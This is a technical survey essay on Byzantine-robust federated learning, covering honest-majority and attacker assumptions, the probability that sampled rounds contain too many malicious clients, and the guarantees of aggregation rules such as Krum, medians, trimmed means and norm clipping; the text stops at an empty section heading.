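# Honest-majority and bounded-attacker assumptions in Byzantine-robust federated learning, and how shared or distinct attacker objectives change them

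## Federated learning, malicious clients and the assumptions made about them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. The owners, called clients, may be people with phones or organisations such as banks and hospitals. A central server coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small enterprises at WeBank.

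Because the server cannot see the clients' data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly, and a malicious client can send back an update designed to harm the model. Robust aggregation rules combine the clients' updates in ways that limit the effect of a few malicious ones. Many of these rules come with proofs, which usually rely on an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the updates the server combines are malicious. The amount of protection also depends on what else the attackers can do and whether they share the same goal.

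### A round of training

In each round of training, the server sends the current model, a list of numbers called parameters, to a random subset of the clients. Each chosen client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the resulting change, called its update. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model.

McMahan and colleagues combine by weighted average, a method they call Federated Averaging or FedAvg. Suppose that $n$ clients take part in round $t$, that client $i$ holds $m_i$ training examples and sends the update $u_i$, and that $m$ is the number of examples held by all $n$ clients together. The model $w_t$ then becomes

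$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, u_i .$$

When all clients hold equally many examples, the sum is just the ordinary mean of the updates.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cross-device learning, where the server samples a small fraction of thousands to billions of phones in each round, from cross-silo learning, where up to a hundred organisations take part in every round. In both settings, honest updates point in somewhat different directions because clients hold different data. One person's photographs or typing habits, for example, do not represent everyone's. This heterogeneity makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

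A single malicious client can greatly distort an average. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients with equal amounts of data. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.05, and the fifth client sends 100. The mean of all five values is 20.84, about twenty times the honest mean. The median, which is the middle value when the five are sorted, is 1.1.

The fifth client can also choose the value of the mean. If it knows that the other four updates sum to 4.2 and wants a mean of −3, it sends −19.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one malicious client can make the result equal any vector. Statisticians express this through the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of malicious updates that can make the error arbitrarily large. For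 the mean of $n$ updates, it is $1/n$ (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*).

The median does better because an attacker can occupy only one place in the ordering per client it controls. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and $n > 2f$, the median always lies between two honest values. With two malicious clients among the five, it would still fall within the range of the three honest values, but three malicious clients could supply the middle value themselves. Real updates are vectors, though (the smallest image network in McMahan and colleagues' paper had 199,210 parameters), and extending the argument beyond single numbers takes work. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, was one early result of that work.

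### Byzantine clients and the worst case

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on unreliable computer systems. In its example, divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal generals in the Byzantine generals problem can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, when they use ordinary messages whose contents the sender controls. The generals have no trusted centre, and a traitor can tell one of them to attack and another to retreat. Federated learning can tolerate a larger fraction of malicious participants because each client sends its update to one server, which the standard analysis assumes is reliable.

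Work on federated learning kept the assumption that traitors can act freely. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine clients can send arbitrary vectors, know the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the other clients' updates, and can plan together. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also lets the attacker take over a different set of machines in each round. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a newer robust rule, still assumes that attackers have full knowledge and can plan together, and limits them only to fewer than half of the clients.

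A proof against such a strong attacker also covers every weaker one, including a phone with a faulty memory chip. But assuming such an attacker may rule out defences that would work well against the attackers a system actually faces. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, raises this possibility for attackers who can tamper only with training data, and suggests that a more tailored rule might work better against them.

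### Four limits on an attacker

The worst-case model limits the attacker in only one way. Other papers limit the attacker in other ways, often several at once. Four kinds of limit are worth distinguishing: how many clients the attackers control, how far each client can move the model, what the attackers know, and whether they can coordinate.

The honest-majority assumption, $f < n/2$, belongs only to the first kind. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that any defence built on majority structure needs it because malicious clients in the majority can define what the server sees as dominant behaviour. The assumption applies to the updates in a round, not the enrolled population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that malicious clients who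 sit out a round do not affect the rule's accuracy in that round. An unlucky draw can also give malicious clients a larger share of a round than of the population, so Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round of their experiments.

The number of malicious clients that is realistic to assume depends on how the attacker obtains them. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found two lines of research that do not address each other's assumptions. One assumes that the attacker breaks into real devices and controls under 1% of clients, while the other assumes that it registers fake ones (Sybil clients, many identities run by one attacker) and controls more than 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculated that an attacker with 25% of the clients of Gboard, which has about a billion installations, would control 250 million phones.

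They also tested plain averaging against an attacker who controls far fewer clients. In their 2021 experiments, with 0.01% of clients sending updates of the attacker's choosing, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on a standard set of small photographs and from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters. These losses fall far short of the total control described by the theorem above. The results are compatible because the theorem is about a round that contains a malicious client, and at this share, with fifty clients per round, only roughly one round in two hundred does.

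A limit on influence applies to each client separately. The most common form is norm bounding, in which the server sets a maximum length for updates and scales down any longer update to that length. With a maximum of 2 in the example above, the update of 100 is reduced to 2 and the mean becomes 1.24. Under a maximum length $\tau$, $f$ malicious clients can still contribute up to $f\tau/n$ together to an equally weighted mean. A maximum set too low also shrinks honest updates. The weights $m_i/m$ in FedAvg give clients with more data more influence, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the size of each client's dataset was highly effective against poisoned data.

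An attacker who can only poison a client's data is more restricted than one who can write the update directly. For example, the gradient of $\max(x, y)$ with respect to either input is 0 or 1, so no choice of data will produce a gradient of 7, but an attacker who controls the device can send one. Because controlling a device is harder than poisoning its data, one estimate puts the realistic share of malicious clients at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for direct manipulation.

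Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by the knowledge they require. Some require knowledge of only the attacker's own clients, others of the honest clients' updates, and a few of the server's aggregation rule. It is hard to assume that attackers don't know the model, because the server sends the current model to every client it samples. An attacker whose client took part some rounds ago has at least an old copy. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who start with little knowledge and gain nearly complete knowledge as training goes on.

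Attackers who coordinate can do more damage than the same number acting independently. Blanchard and colleagues considered a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It withstands one malicious client but fails against two, because one can send an update far from the rest so that its partner's has the smallest total. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, where earlier participants make later participants' attacks easier. A single operator with many Sybil clients can do both without needing anyone else's cooperation.

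### What the attackers want

None of these limits specifies the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack leaves accuracy intact but adds a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input activates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The trigger can be a small mark added to the picture or, in a subtler version, the car's green colour itself. Researchers measure an untargeted attack by the fall in accuracy and a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it works.

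The line between untargeted and targeted attacks is not always clear (an attack that ruins the model for everyone except one small group is a bit of both), but a defence against one often fails against the other. A backdoor needs only a narrow change to the model, and the malicious updates can look much like honest ones. A defence may therefore depend on what attackers want as well as on an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* makes the standard assumptions that attackers are in the minority, may coordinate and may know the current model, but it also assumes that they want only to lower accuracy, which leaves backdoors out of scope.

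When there are several attackers, whether they share a goal is a separate question from whether they coordinate. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), for instance, combines the two, describing colluding attackers as agreeing on one strategy and non-colluding attackers as having different objectives or strategies. Attackers can also share a goal without coordinating, or coordinate while pursuing different goals.

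| | Coordinated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared objective** | One operator directs a botnet of phones to spoil a keyboard's word predictions. | Fans of the same singer, strangers to each other, feed a music app false listening data to push that singer. |
| **Distinct objectives** | A marketing agency runs fake clients for several customers and promotes a different product through each group. | Rival firms training a joint recommendation model each try to promote their own product. |

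Most research assumes that malicious clients coordinate and share an objective. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies independent attackers with different objectives. It observes that earlier work on backdoors mainly assumed cooperation and argues that independent attackers are the more realistic threat. *Act in Collusion* (2024) considers one adversary that plants several different backdoors through separate clients. The backdoors can interfere with each other when the server aggregates the clients' updates, which a single adversary can plan around but independent attackers cannot. Attackers who share an objective without coordinating appear to be the least studied case. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* compares attackers who coordinate with attackers who act individually and expects the first group to be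 more effective, but it doesn't specify whether the individual attackers share an objective.

A shared objective does not guarantee similar updates, either. Clients that each send random noise to spoil the model share an objective, but their updates have no common direction. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor attack that splits one trigger into pieces and trains a different piece into each malicious client's update. The honest-majority condition limits only the number of malicious clients, so twenty in a round of fifty satisfy $f < n/2$ whether one attacker controls them all or they belong to twenty rival attackers.

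### Questions for an assessor

Readers choosing a defence or judging a claim of robustness can take the questions below in order. The number of attackers comes first because a theorem that assumes a malicious minority doesn't apply once attackers can make up half the clients in a round.

1. How many malicious updates could one round contain? The answer depends on how the server samples clients and on what an extra identity costs an attacker.
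2. Which harm matters: lost accuracy, a backdoor, or both?
3. What limits each malicious client's influence and knowledge, and does the system enforce that limit or merely hope for it?
4. Does the rule's guarantee cover this $n$ and this $f$? The proof for Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so in a round of ten it covers three malicious clients, where an honest majority alone would allow four.
5. How much do the honest clients' data differ, and does the guarantee allow for that much?
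6. Do the attackers share an objective, can they coordinate, and did anyone test the rule against that combination?
7. If an honest majority is not credible, what else can the server rely on, such as a small clean dataset of its own?

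## Estimating how many malicious clients a round can contain

An honest majority has to hold in every round, but an assessor can usually estimate only $q$, the malicious share of all $N$ enrolled clients. To estimate $f$, the number of malicious clients in one round, the assessor has to allow for rounds that by chance draw a malicious share larger than $q$.

### What share to assume

Published figures for $q$ in deployed systems are based on how expensive and difficult an attack would be, not on measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their 2021 limits (0.1% of clients for data poisoning, 0.01% for direct manipulation of updates) from earlier surveys and discussions with experts. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent a botnet, and then evade anti-malware services and keep updating its code to match an app that changes often. It could instead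 use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware. Someone able to control a tenth of the clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, would probably control the server as well, which puts the attack outside the standard analysis.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also consider the 20% to 50% of malicious clients commonly assumed in attack research too high, but they settle on 1% to 10%. This is ten to a thousand times the older limits and is also based on the cost of a botnet. They also found that only three of fourteen federated learning platforms offered a robust aggregation rule. Because the estimates differ so much, it makes sense to run the calculations below at both ends of the range.

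All these figures rest on the assumption that every client is a separate device or organisation. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider already blocks Sybil clients, and argue that a provider who can't should fix that before deploying federated learning. Where joining is unrestricted, $q$ has no upper limit. In 2024 Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target app. A hundred compromised clients would then cost $10,000, and a hundred fake ones $100. An attacker could therefore add 1,000 fake clients to a system of 1,000 honest ones for $1,000.

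Some systems can make fake identities hard to create. Hospitals, for instance, are licensed, and Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, used that licensing to control who may send updates. They split real patient records among ten simulated hospitals, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, and added Sybil clients. Three robust aggregation rules withstood the Sybils while they were a minority. All three failed when half the participants were Sybils that had trained on real records with the labels reversed.

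They then had the system accept updates only from senders with a credential from an accountable authority, such as a licensing board. This check rejected every unauthorised submission and kept performance at its attack-free level with up to 60% Sybils among the senders. It did nothing about licensed hospitals that reversed their own labels, though the check followed by a coordinate-wise median (the median of each parameter separately) withstood both. So credentials make it possible to count clients, but someone still has to argue that most of the credentialed ones are honest. The scheme also fails if the authority is corrupt or loses its signing key. (Looking for Sybils by the similarity of their updates is a different kind of defence, with its own weaknesses.)

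### From a share to a number per round

Suppose that the server draws $n$ clients at random from a large population of which a share $q$ is malicious. The probability that at least $k$ of them are malicious is

$$P(f \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{n-i}.$$

If 10% of clients are malicious and each round samples ten, a round contains one malicious client on average. A round loses its honest majority if at least five of its clients are malicious, which has probability 0.16%, or about one round in 600. The probability of at least one such round in $T$ independent rounds is $1-(1-P)^T$, where $P$ is the probability for one round. For 1,000 rounds, this is about 80%. Four or more malicious clients, too many for Krum at $n = 10$, occur in 1.3% of rounds, or about thirteen rounds in 1,000 on average.

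Larger rounds reduce the risk very quickly when $q$ is well below one half:

| Clients per round | At least half malicious in a given round, $q$ = 10% | At least once in 1,000 rounds, $q$ = 10% | At least once in 1,000 rounds, $q$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.7% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.000004% | 0.004% | 21% |
| 50 | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a billion | 0.2% |

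Krum's condition is stricter than an honest majority, so rounds are more likely to violate it. In a round of 20 clients, it allows at most eight malicious ones. With $q$ at 10%, the chance of exceeding that limit at least once in 1,000 rounds is 5.8%, compared with 0.7% for losing the honest majority. If $q$ is 0.1%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, even rounds of ten clients are very unlikely to exceed Krum's limit.

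The binomial formula treats each draw as independent. In a small population, every malicious client drawn leaves fewer to draw, and the exact distribution is the hypergeometric one, which *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* recommends for finite populations:

$$P(f = i) = \frac{\binom{F}{i}\binom{N-F}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

where $F$ is the number of malicious clients among all $N$. For ten malicious clients in a population of 100, the chance that a round of ten loses its honest majority falls from 0.16% to 0.07%, and the chance over 1,000 rounds from 80% to 49%.

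Chen, Zhao and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that research overstates the danger. In their example, the server samples 10 of 100 clients, and an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100. That figure is correct for an attacker who needs to succeed reliably in every round. But a defender who relies on a per-round guarantee has to worry about occasional rounds with four or more malicious clients, and an attacker who controls only ten of the 100 can produce those.

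The paper's second example has the same problem. It gives a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds, because each client has a one-in-ten chance of selection per round. That is the chance that one particular client is selected in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one of them is selected in each of the five rounds is about 13%.

### How many clients to sample

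The server can also work backwards from the risk it accepts to the sample size. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved a sufficient condition. With probability at least $p$, every one of $T$ rounds contains fewer than $k$ malicious clients if $q < k/n < 1/2$ and

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(k/n,\; q)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

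Here $D$ measures how far apart two shares are. Rounds can therefore be small if the server tolerates a share well above $q$, but must be large if it tolerates barely more than $q$. Sampling every client also works, because the makeup of the round is then not random.

Because $n$ appears on both sides, Allouah and colleagues also give a sample size from which some suitable $k$ always exists:

$$n_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(1/2,\; q)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

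For 150 clients of which 15 are malicious, 500 rounds and $p = 0.99$, this gives a sample of 26 clients per round. The condition then holds for $k = 12$, so the server can assume at most 11 malicious clients in any round. Tripling the rounds to 1,500 raises the sample only to 29, because the sample size depends on $T$ only through $\log T$.

These thresholds are conservative. Summing the binomial probabilities directly shows that sampling 17 clients per round would keep an honest majority through all 500 rounds with 99% probability. For a 2024 experiment with 30 malicious clients out of 150, the formula gives a minimum of 57 clients per round, but training failed only when the server sampled fewer than 30.

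There is still a reason to sample more than the minimum. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the lasting error that malicious clients cause is proportional to the share the server allows for, at least with the best rules. At 26 clients that share is 11/26, or 42%, although only 10% of the population is malicious. Larger samples bring the two closer together. The benefit levels off at a second threshold,

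$$n_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-q)^2},\; \frac{3}{q}\right\} \ln\frac{4T}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2,$$

beyond which more clients can improve the error by no more than a constant factor. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 500 rounds, it comes to 186, a little under a fifth of the population.

### When clients come and go

So far the server has chosen $n$. When connections are unreliable, as with satellites that pass in and out of view, the server can only use the clients that are connected. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (November 2026) models this by having each client join a round independently with some probability, so $n$ varies too. The chance of a bad round is then an average of the hypergeometric probabilities over all possible round sizes.

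Its main example has 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and a rule that tolerates less than a third of participants being malicious. When each client joins 2% of the time, the average round has four participants, and more than 21% of rounds break the rule's condition. For a rule that needs only an honest majority, the same formula gives about 10%. As participation falls further, the risk eventually stops rising and approaches 15%, the chance that a single client is malicious, because almost every non-empty round then has only one client.

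Breaking the condition doesn't always ruin the model, because the damage also depends on what the attackers send and how the honest updates vary. In the paper's simulation, attackers reversed the sign of their updates while the server estimated parameters with a coordinate-wise median. The squared error fell below 0.001 with 30% participation but levelled off near 0.01 with 3%. At 3%, training still made progress but ended up less accurate.

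The independence assumption is the weak point of these calculations. Satellites come into view on a schedule, so one bad round may follow another. Malicious clients can also choose when to join. If they join with probability $p_B$ and honest clients with probability $p_H$, the expected share among participants is approximately

$$\frac{q\,p_B}{q\,p_B + (1-q)\,p_H}.$$

If 10% of the population is malicious and always available, and honest clients are available a tenth of the time, the expected malicious share of a round is 53%. No choice of $n$ helps, because larger samples only bring the share in each round closer to 53%. Among other measures, the paper recommends limiting this effect by capping the weight of clients that join much more often than expected.

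To guard against rounds that draw too many malicious clients by chance, the paper recommends a minimum round size. In the simulation at 3% participation, skipping every round with fewer than eight clients removed the error spikes but slowed training. Holding updates until at least eight had arrived also removed the spikes, without slowing training. But eight is a low minimum, because if 15% of clients are malicious, a round of exactly eight loses its honest majority about 2% of the time. Over the simulation's 300 rounds, the threshold from Allouah and colleagues would be 37. Collecting that many updates at six clients per round takes about six rounds, and by then the oldest updates are based on an outdated model.

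### Setting the estimate too low or too high

Many aggregation rules take as an input the number of malicious clients to withstand. The server never learns the true number, $f$, so it has to supply an estimate, $\hat f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the harm caused by underestimating $f$ and by overestimating it.

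An estimate that is too low may leave no protection. The trimmed mean discards the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two malicious ones send 100 each. With $\hat f = 2$ the result is 1.1. With $\hat f = 1$ one 100 remains and the result is about 34, which the attackers can raise as high as they like by sending larger values. Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that for every $\hat f$ there is a rule that is robust against $\hat f$ malicious clients but has no error bound against any larger number. They also constructed training problems that satisfy all the usual assumptions but on which an underestimate makes the loss grow without limit.

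Too high an estimate has a cost even when nobody attacks. The proof uses a measure of robustness $\kappa$, defined so that the squared error of the aggregate is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. For $\hat f \ge f$, no rule built to withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

A simple case shows where this bound comes from. Suppose that $\hat f$ honest clients have unusual data and send 1, while everyone else, including the $f$ malicious clients, sends 0. The server can't rule out that the $n - \hat f$ clients that sent 0 are the honest ones. Their updates have no variance, so the rule is allowed no error and must return 0. But the honest mean is $\hat f/(n-f)$, because the clients with unusual data were honest too. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the honest updates gives the bound.

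A server that prepares for $\hat f$ attackers may have to ignore $\hat f$ honest clients. In a round of 26 clients, three of them malicious, the bound on $\kappa$ is 0.15 when the server estimates the number of attackers correctly and 0.92 when it estimates 11. Chen, Zhang and Huang also found a rule whose $\kappa$ is at most 84 times the bound, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor, though that factor may be large.

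Their experiments trained an image classifier on sixteen clients with the trimmed mean. When four malicious clients sent random noise, estimating that there were three left accuracy between 11% and 26% (random guessing gives 10%). The correct estimate of four gave 55% when the clients' data differed strongly and 76% when they were nearly alike. An estimate of seven, the highest possible, gave 44% and 74%. With no malicious clients, raising the estimate from zero to seven reduced accuracy from 66% to 43% with strongly differing data, but only from 80% to 78% with similar data.

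Underestimating by one was therefore much worse than overestimating by three, even against a simple noise attack. A generous estimate loses little accuracy when clients have similar data, but it can lose more than twenty points when their data are very different. In that case, a server would do better to sample more clients, so that a safe $\hat f$ is a smaller fraction of the round. The coordinate-wise median needs no estimate, but it does not avoid this loss because it is the same as a trimmed mean with the highest possible $\hat f$.

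### Small groups and unequal weights

When every hospital in a group takes part in every round, the number of malicious clients stays the same because clients are not sampled. Percentages are of little use for such small groups, since one hospital in six is already 17%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation unlikely among organisations bound by contract, but a miscalibrated scanner or mixed-up labels can also make a client Byzantine. An assessor should therefore ask whether the aggregation rule can withstand even one Byzantine client.

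Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on real medical datasets from groups of four and six institutions. Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, and Bulyan, which uses Krum to select updates and then trims them, requires $n \ge 4f + 3$. The median needs only an honest majority. Applying the same conditions to eight hospitals gives the last column:

| Largest tolerable $f$ | 4 hospitals | 6 hospitals | 8 hospitals |
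|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Krum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers assume that each hospital's update counts equally, but some systems weight updates by data size in the robust rule, as FedAvg does. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights, added in order from the smallest value to the largest, reaches one half. If one client holds more than half the data, the weighted median is always that client's update.

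This happened in one of Malkani's datasets, a collection of skin images from six centres, one of which holds 53.4% of the training images. When all six centres were honest, the weighted median copied that centre's update, and the other five had almost no influence. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Malkani separated the effect of the attack from the loss of the centre's honest data by comparing each run with one in which the centre was absent. The attack itself reduced accuracy by 25 points with the weighted median and by 4 points with the unweighted median.

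Weighting clients by data size can matter even when no client holds half the data. In a cancer dataset whose largest region held 28.6% of the patients, applying weights inside the robust step made an attack by that region 1.6 to 2.2 times as damaging. Malkani recommends selecting or trimming updates by count first, then applying weights only to those that remain. On the skin images, a trimmed mean weighted this way lost 3 points under the attack.

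For a rule that uses weights throughout, the honest-majority condition applies to weight, so the $f$ heaviest clients must together hold less than half of the total weight. Suppose eight hospitals hold 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the data. An unweighted median tolerates three malicious hospitals, but a median weighted by data tolerates only one, because the two largest hospitals together hold 55%.

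Even that holds only if clients report their true sample sizes. Malkani assumes that hospitals do, but Tertulino and colleagues point out that a client can dominate a weighted mean just by claiming a large sample. If eight hospitals have 1,000 records each and one claims 7,001, that hospital gets more than half the weight. A server that cannot verify the sizes should cap them or weight all clients equally.

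## Choosing an aggregation rule and reading its guarantee

Once the server has an estimate of $f$, it can choose how to combine the updates. Krum and Multi-Krum keep updates that have close neighbours, medians and the trimmed mean take a middle value, and norm clipping shortens long updates. Researchers now usually state the resulting protection as a value of $\kappa$, the robustness measure from the previous section. The published values are only upper bounds, though, and ranking the rules by them can give the wrong order.

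### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, returns one of the updates it receives. The server works through three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

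In the first example, five clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. With $f = 1$, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. The four honest updates score 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, and the malicious one scores about 19,500. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, so Krum breaks the tie by client number and returns 1.0.

The proof is hardest when Krum selects a malicious update. At least $n-2f-2$ of that update's neighbours are honest, and the condition $2f+2<n$ keeps this number above zero. The selected update's score is no higher than any honest update's score. Each honest update has only $n-f-2$ neighbours, but there are $n-f-1$ other honest updates, so at least one of them is at least as far away as every neighbour, including malicious ones. Distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest scores, which in turn limit how far the selected update can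 be from its honest neighbours.

Blanchard and colleagues also needed two assumptions about the honest updates. They must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient $g$ (the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest), which in practice means that clients have similar data. They must also contain little noise. If $\delta$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$, the proof requires $\eta\,\delta < \lVert g\rVert$, where

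$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

In a round of eleven clients, $\eta$ is 5.0 if one client is malicious and 15.7 if four are, which is the largest number of attackers the proof allows. The noise must therefore stay below a fifth of the gradient's length with one attacker and about a sixteenth with four. Clients can reduce noise by averaging over more examples, but it falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so protection against four attackers instead of one takes about ten times as many examples per update.

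The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the noise condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a nearly flat region of the loss, where the remaining noise can hide malicious updates.

Krum's computation grows as $n^2(d+\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $d$ is the number of model parameters. With fifty clients, the server computes 1,225 pairwise distances, each over all $d$ parameters. It also discards every client's update except one.

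Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several low-scoring updates. The 2017 version runs Krum $m$ times and removes the selected update each time, which multiplies the computation by $m$. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left its robustness as an open question, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof. Practitioners were already using Multi-Krum before then. Bareilles and colleagues list experiments, some from 2025, in which it was more robust than Krum and trained faster.

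### The medians and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter as a separate list of $n$ numbers. Whenever $f<n/2$, both stay inside the range of the honest values, however large or small the malicious values are. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives the argument for the trimmed mean. A malicious value larger than every honest value must be among the $f$ largest, which the server discards. The same holds at the lower end.

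This argument requires no assumption about how honest clients' data are distributed. Neither rule takes much computation, since the median's running time grows as $nd$ and the trimmed mean's grows as $nd\log n$ because it sorts the values.

Treating parameters separately has a drawback even when everyone is honest. If three clients learn different things and send the updates $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the mean is one third in every coordinate, but the median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model does not change. A coordinate-wise median can also miss some attacks. *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines the scores of several language models acting as judges, points out that a vector can be unusual as a whole while each of its coordinates looks ordinary.

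*RoPoLL* uses the geometric median instead, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-u_i\rVert .$$

Because the distances are not squared, every update pulls on the result equally, however far away it is. For a single parameter, the result is the ordinary median. Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median needs no estimate of $f$. It has no closed-form solution, so the server approximates it to precision $\epsilon$, in computation time that grows as $nd + d/\epsilon^2$.

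When clients have similar data, statistics can say how much accuracy the two coordinate-wise rules lose. Suppose that $N$ clients hold $s$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved that, apart from constants and logarithms, the error is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}} \quad\text{for the trimmed mean, and}\quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sN}}+\frac{1}{s} \quad\text{for the median.}$$

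The median's bound holds under weaker assumptions about the distribution of the gradients. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and a tenth of the clients malicious, all three terms equal 0.01. The extra term matters most when each client has little data, and adding clients doesn't reduce it.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping is another name for norm bounding. With a maximum length of $M$, the server replaces each update $u_i$ with

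$$\frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert u_i\rVert/M)}$$

before averaging. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows $M$. The server then gains nothing by rejecting long updates outright, because the attacker would simply stay below the limit. Clipping is cheap and assumes nothing about $f$, but it limits only the length of an update and not its direction. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) found that backdoors can survive even a tight limit, and recommends other defences on top of it.

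Servers often clip updates first and then apply a robust rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that clipping with a fixed limit can destroy the robust rule's guarantee. For example, if every honest client sends 3 and the limit is 2, the robust rule receives only values of at most 2, so the result is wrong by at least 1 even though the honest clients agree perfectly. In the paper's experiments, with ten honest clients holding very different data and three malicious ones, a fixed limit helped against reversed updates but failed completely against reversed labels.

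Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the longest $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$ to the length of the next longest. In the five-client example, $k$ is 1, so ARC cuts the 100 to 1.2. With $n=11$ and $f=4$, it shortens five of the eleven updates. The server must still apply a robust rule afterward, but that rule's guarantee still holds with a somewhat larger $\kappa$.

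Another variant, centered clipping, limits each update's distance from a reference point instead of the update's length. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues object in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) that the proof for centered clipping requires knowing the variance of the gradients in advance and applies only when less than about a tenth of clients are malicious.

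### What $\kappa$ promises

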